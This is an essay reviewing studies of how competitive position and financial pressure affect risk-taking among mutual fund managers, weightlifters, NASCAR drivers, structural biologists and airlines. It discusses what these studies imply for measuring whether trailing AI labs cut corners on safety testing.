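A mutual fund pools savers' money and invests it. Its managers usually earn a percentage of the money in the fund, and savers tend to move their money into the funds that did best over the year. A fund that is behind in June could attract a lot of new money with a lucky second half, so its managers have a reason to gamble. If the gamble fails, the savers bear most of the loss.

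Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, studied 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year then raised their volatility, the size of the swings in their returns, more than winning funds did. An article in strategy+business describes a similar test over 12 years, which compared each fund's change in risk with the median change. If position made no difference, half of the losers and half of the winners would be above the median. The article reports that the losers raised their risk more, and that the pattern was much stronger in the last few years.

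Comparing each fund with itself earlier in the same year removes an important confounder, the manager's usual taste for risk. A fund whose manager always invests boldly will be highly volatile in both halves of the year. But the researchers had to use the returns that followed to infer how much risk managers chose.

*Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Busse, 2001) compared monthly and daily returns from 1985 to 1995. In the monthly data, losing funds again appeared to have raised their risk more than winning funds. That result disappeared in the daily data.

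Busse traced the difference to *autocorrelation*, where one day's return helps predict the next day's. Chalmers, Edelen and Kadlec (1999), in *Predictable changes in NAV*, found positive autocorrelation in funds' daily returns, so good days tended to follow good days. Stale prices can cause this, because a fund may value a share at the price of its last trade. If a small company's shares don't trade after afternoon news, the news doesn't affect the fund's value until the next day.

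When good days cluster together, their gains add up over the month instead of cancelling out against bad days. Let σ² be the variance of daily returns (the square of their standard deviation) and ρ the correlation between one day's return and the next. If the correlation lasts only one day, the variance of the return over a month of 21 trading days is

21σ² × (1 + 2 × (20/21) × ρ) ≈ 21σ² × (1 + 1.9ρ).

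Suppose ρ rises from 0 in the first half of the year to 0.2 in the second, while the manager takes the same risk every day. Daily volatility stays the same, but monthly volatility rises by about 17%. If this happens more often at losing funds than at winning ones, the losing managers will appear to have gambled in a study based on monthly data.

Volatility estimates from monthly data are also very imprecise. If returns are independent and follow a bell curve, an estimate from six monthly returns has a typical error of about 32%, compared with 6% for an estimate from 126 daily returns. A larger sample of funds would reduce the effect of these random errors, but it wouldn't remove the bias from autocorrelation.

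Even daily volatility can rise without any decision by the manager, because shares that have fallen in price tend to become more volatile. A losing fund can therefore look as if it is gambling when it has kept the same shares.

Busse didn't settle whether losing managers take more risk, and economists with data on hundreds of funds still disagreed nearly ten years after the original study. In *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry*, Jans and Otten (2005) report that Goriaev, Nijman and Werker found the monthly tests more robust to autocorrelation than the daily ones. They also cite 2003 work by Taylor in which the winning managers gamble.

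A study of AI labs could make a similar mistake with safety grades, which can drop just because a lab discloses less. Researchers should check any result based on grades against more direct evidence of the labs' decisions, such as dated records of each test.

### Weightlifters who announce their risks

Weightlifting avoids this problem because athletes must announce each weight before they try to lift it. They get three attempts at each of two lifts, and their score is the sum of the heaviest successful attempt at each. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the attempt succeeds but is more likely to end in failure. The announced weight therefore shows how much risk the athlete chose to take, regardless of the outcome.

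In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The ranking changes after every round of attempts. An athlete's best and worst positions during a competition were 6.4 places apart on average, so the researchers could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

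That comparison removes differences in strength, training and nationality, which don't change between attempts. It also removes differences in athletes' general boldness, the equivalent of a founder's attitude to risk. The researchers also adjusted for the weight announced for the previous attempt and whether that lift succeeded, because an athlete who succeeds must add at least 1 kilogram.

Weightlifters took the least risk when they were in first place. The weight they announced rose steadily as their rank fell to sixth, where they asked for at least 1.8 kilograms more than they would have as leaders. That is about half of the average increase from one round to the next. A simpler analysis, which doesn't correct for the bias that arises because an athlete's rank depends on earlier lifts, gives 0.9 kilograms. The effect shrank further down the ranking, and athletes below 17th place took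 no more risk than the leader.

This rise and fall resembles the race models in which only close followers gamble. The athletes seem to have been responding to what they could still win. The largest jumps in risk were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete just misses a medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kilograms more when the rival above was close and the rival below was far away, and 1.2 kilograms less when it was the other way round.

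Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes lifted better when they were behind. At the same weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than when leading, perhaps because there was less pressure. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about 1.2 points, so the additional 1.8 kilograms would have lowered it by only about 2 points. Athletes in sixth place therefore failed less often than when leading, even though they took more risk.

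A researcher who counted failed lifts would therefore have concluded that the leaders were the reckless ones. Counting incidents at AI labs could mislead in the same way.

In an article for the World Economic Forum (2017), Genakos suggested that a drug company behind in a patent race may likewise start exploring riskier projects. But a failed research project mostly loses investors' money, and a failed lift mostly sets back the athlete who chose the weight, so we can't infer from either example whether trailing competitors become more willing to endanger other people.

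*Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* examined professional teams that began a two-stage tournament under unequal conditions. The data didn't support the prediction that trailing teams would take more risk in the final stage because they had nothing to lose.

### Drivers with rivals close behind

A competitor who is ahead can also feel pressure from those just below. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied this in NASCAR, an American racing series in which drivers collect points over a season. They counted the rivals who could overtake each driver in the standings, and linked more of this "crowding from below" to more crashes.

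NASCAR drivers race many times a year, so researchers can compare the same driver's behavior when many rivals are close behind and when few are. This separates the effect of crowding from the driver's skill and usual aggression.

However, crashes are a much worse measure of chosen risk than announced weights. A careful driver can crash because of someone else's mistake. Drivers with similar points may also have similarly fast cars and spend more of the race side by side, which would cause more crashes even if nobody drove more aggressively.

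Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012) found in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* that, in the races before the season's playoffs, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points. They also found more accidents in the playoff races.

If labs behave like these drivers, being second could matter even when the gap is tiny, as it was for OpenAI in late October 2026. A study that measured only how many months each lab trailed the leader would treat such a lab as tied for first and miss the effect.

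### Biologists who can't see who is ahead

Competition can lower standards even when nobody knows who is ahead. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and submit them to the Protein Data Bank, a public database. Several teams may be working on the same protein in secret. A team that spends longer can produce a more accurate model, but another team may publish first.

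Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein was from facts researchers knew before they started, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They judged quality by three technical measures that the database calculates or checks itself, so authors can't inflate them.

They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of promise with proteins at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other to study the promising ones. Researchers finished work on the promising ones more than two months faster, and the quality of their results was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

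Careless researchers might prefer to work on promising proteins. To check this, Hill and Stein compared each lead researcher's work on promising proteins with the same person's work on others. The difference in quality fell from about 0.7 to 0.5 standard deviations, so researchers' choice of proteins may explain part of it, but most of it remained. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

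Promising proteins might also be harder to solve well, which could confound the result. Adjusting for protein size changed the result by only about 10%. Hill and Stein also made a comparison with publicly funded groups whose mission is to map many kinds of protein. These groups care less about being first, and only 19% of their results appeared in papers, compared with 83% for other researchers. If promising proteins were harder to solve, the quality of the public groups' work on them should have fallen too. After subtracting the public groups' decline, Hill and Stein attributed a drop in quality of 0.4 standard deviations to competition.

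They then ran a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Scientists who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. They may not act as they said they would, but random assignment rules out the explanation that careless scientists chose competitive projects.

These results fit the race model in which having many competitors makes each one less careful, including the leader. They don't measure the effect of being behind, because the teams can't see each other's progress and so no team knows it is trailing.

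The losing teams in these races still get much of the credit. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that a team beaten to publication gets 21% fewer citations. Competition can therefore lower quality even when second place is worth having, as it is in AI.

Later work on the same proteins recovered most of the lost quality, at an estimated cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI lab can't correct a poor release of model weights by redoing the work, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published.

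### Airlines that run short of money

Airlines are more like AI labs in that neglecting safety can kill their customers. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether they had more accidents in the year after a low operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue). Using the previous year's profit reduces the risk of reverse causation, since an accident can't lower profits already reported.

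In Rose's study of airlines, an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The 95% confidence interval for this first estimate just included zero, but the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. Consistently bad managers who lose money and neglect safety can't explain that result, because they would affect the airline's average too.

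Rose also adjusted for the year, which removes the effect of technology that made all airlines safer. Her method can't account for everything that changed at one airline in a particular year. For example, a rapid expansion could lower profits and strain maintenance crews at the same time.

The link was clearest among the smaller airlines. For each percentage point that a small airline's margin rose above its own average, it had about 2.8% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines may find it easier to raise money. The difference between small and large airlines in the accident data could have been due to chance, but data on less serious incidents also pointed to a stronger effect at small airlines.

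Those incident reports may have been incomplete. After adjustment for other factors, international flights had only 1% to 5% as many reported incidents as domestic ones, even though the accident data suggested that international flights were more dangerous. Rose thought airlines were probably leaving out incidents abroad, where regulators could less easily check. AI labs have similar freedom over what they report about models that only their own staff use.

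### Separating money from rank

Rose measured a shortage of money, which is different from a low rank. The country's largest airline can lose money while a small one is very profitable. An AI lab's rank may not match its finances either. In late October 2026, Meta was further behind the frontier than OpenAI but under less financial pressure because of its advertising revenue.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the chance of a reckless release depends on both position and money:

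| | Enough money | Short of money |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 10% | 25% |
| Behind | 12% | 27% |

Suppose also that 20 of 100 leading labs are short of money, compared with 80 of 100 trailing labs. The leading labs then make 13 reckless releases, 8 from labs with enough money and 5 from labs short of it. The trailing labs make 24, with 2.4 from labs with enough money and 21.6 from labs short of it. Rank directly accounts for only 2 points of the 11-point gap, and money accounts for the other 9.

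All 11 points are an effect of being behind if the trailing labs ran short of money because customers left for better models, but only 2 points are if the labs were already short of money before they fell behind. In both cases, patient investors could remove 9 of the 11 points without moving any lab up the ranking. A regulator would also learn more from the labs' financial accounts than from their benchmark scores.

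A later study by Madsen complicates Rose's result. According to BYU, where the work was done, the study examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% that an airline's performance was above or below its profit goal.

According to Madsen, the most dangerous airlines were those close to their targets, where a small saving on safety might have been enough to reach them. Rose, by contrast, found more accidents as profits fell. The studies cover different periods and measure financial pressure differently, so both could be right. If Madsen's pattern applied to AI labs, a lab just short of its revenue target could be more tempted to shorten its tests than one that had missed its target by half.

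### How closely AI labs resemble these competitors

The fields differ from AI in ways that affect how much their results can tell us about labs.

| Field | Who bears the harm | How often position changes | Can outsiders see the chosen risk? | Who gets the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | Mostly savers | Daily | Only through returns and holdings | Top funds attract the most new money |
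| Weightlifting | The athlete | After every round | Yes, before each lift | Mostly the top three |
| NASCAR | The driver and others on the track | After every race | Partly, through crashes | Many drivers, with more for the top ones |
| Structural biology | Anyone who relies on the result | Teams can't see it | Partly, through quality scores | The first team, with a large share for the second |
| Airlines | Passengers, crew and the airline | Profits change every year | Partly, through accidents and incidents | Several airlines can be profitable |
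| AI labs | Often people outside the lab | Within weeks or months | Rarely | Several labs can earn large revenues |

A lab may be more willing to gamble than a weightlifter because other people would bear much of the harm. But this applies to leading labs as well as trailing ones, so it could make the whole industry more reckless without making the difference in risk-taking between leaders and laggards any larger than it is in weightlifting.

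Weightlifting is a good setting for research because ranks change often, but this also makes it unlike AI. An athlete who drops from first to sixth can ask for a heavier weight within minutes, while a lab may need months to train its next model, and its position may have changed again before testing begins. Researchers might therefore find a clearer effect in decisions that labs can make quickly, such as whether to bring a launch forward.

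Ranks are also hard to compare across fields, because an athlete in sixth place may be one good lift from a medal, while the sixth-best AI lab may be a year behind the leader. The weightlifting results are a better guide to AI labs if researchers look at how close a lab is to something it could still win, such as a large contract or the top spot for coding, rather than at its rank.

Labs could announce their plans in advance, as the weightlifters did. Before training a model, a lab would tell an independent auditor how many days of safety testing it planned, and the auditor would later record how many days the lab spent. The plan would already reflect the lab's usual caution and how dangerous it expected the model to be. If labs cut their tests below the plan mainly after a rival had overtaken them, that would be strong evidence that falling behind makes them reckless. Labs could avoid embarrassment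 by filing very short plans, so researchers would also have to compare each plan with the lab's earlier ones.
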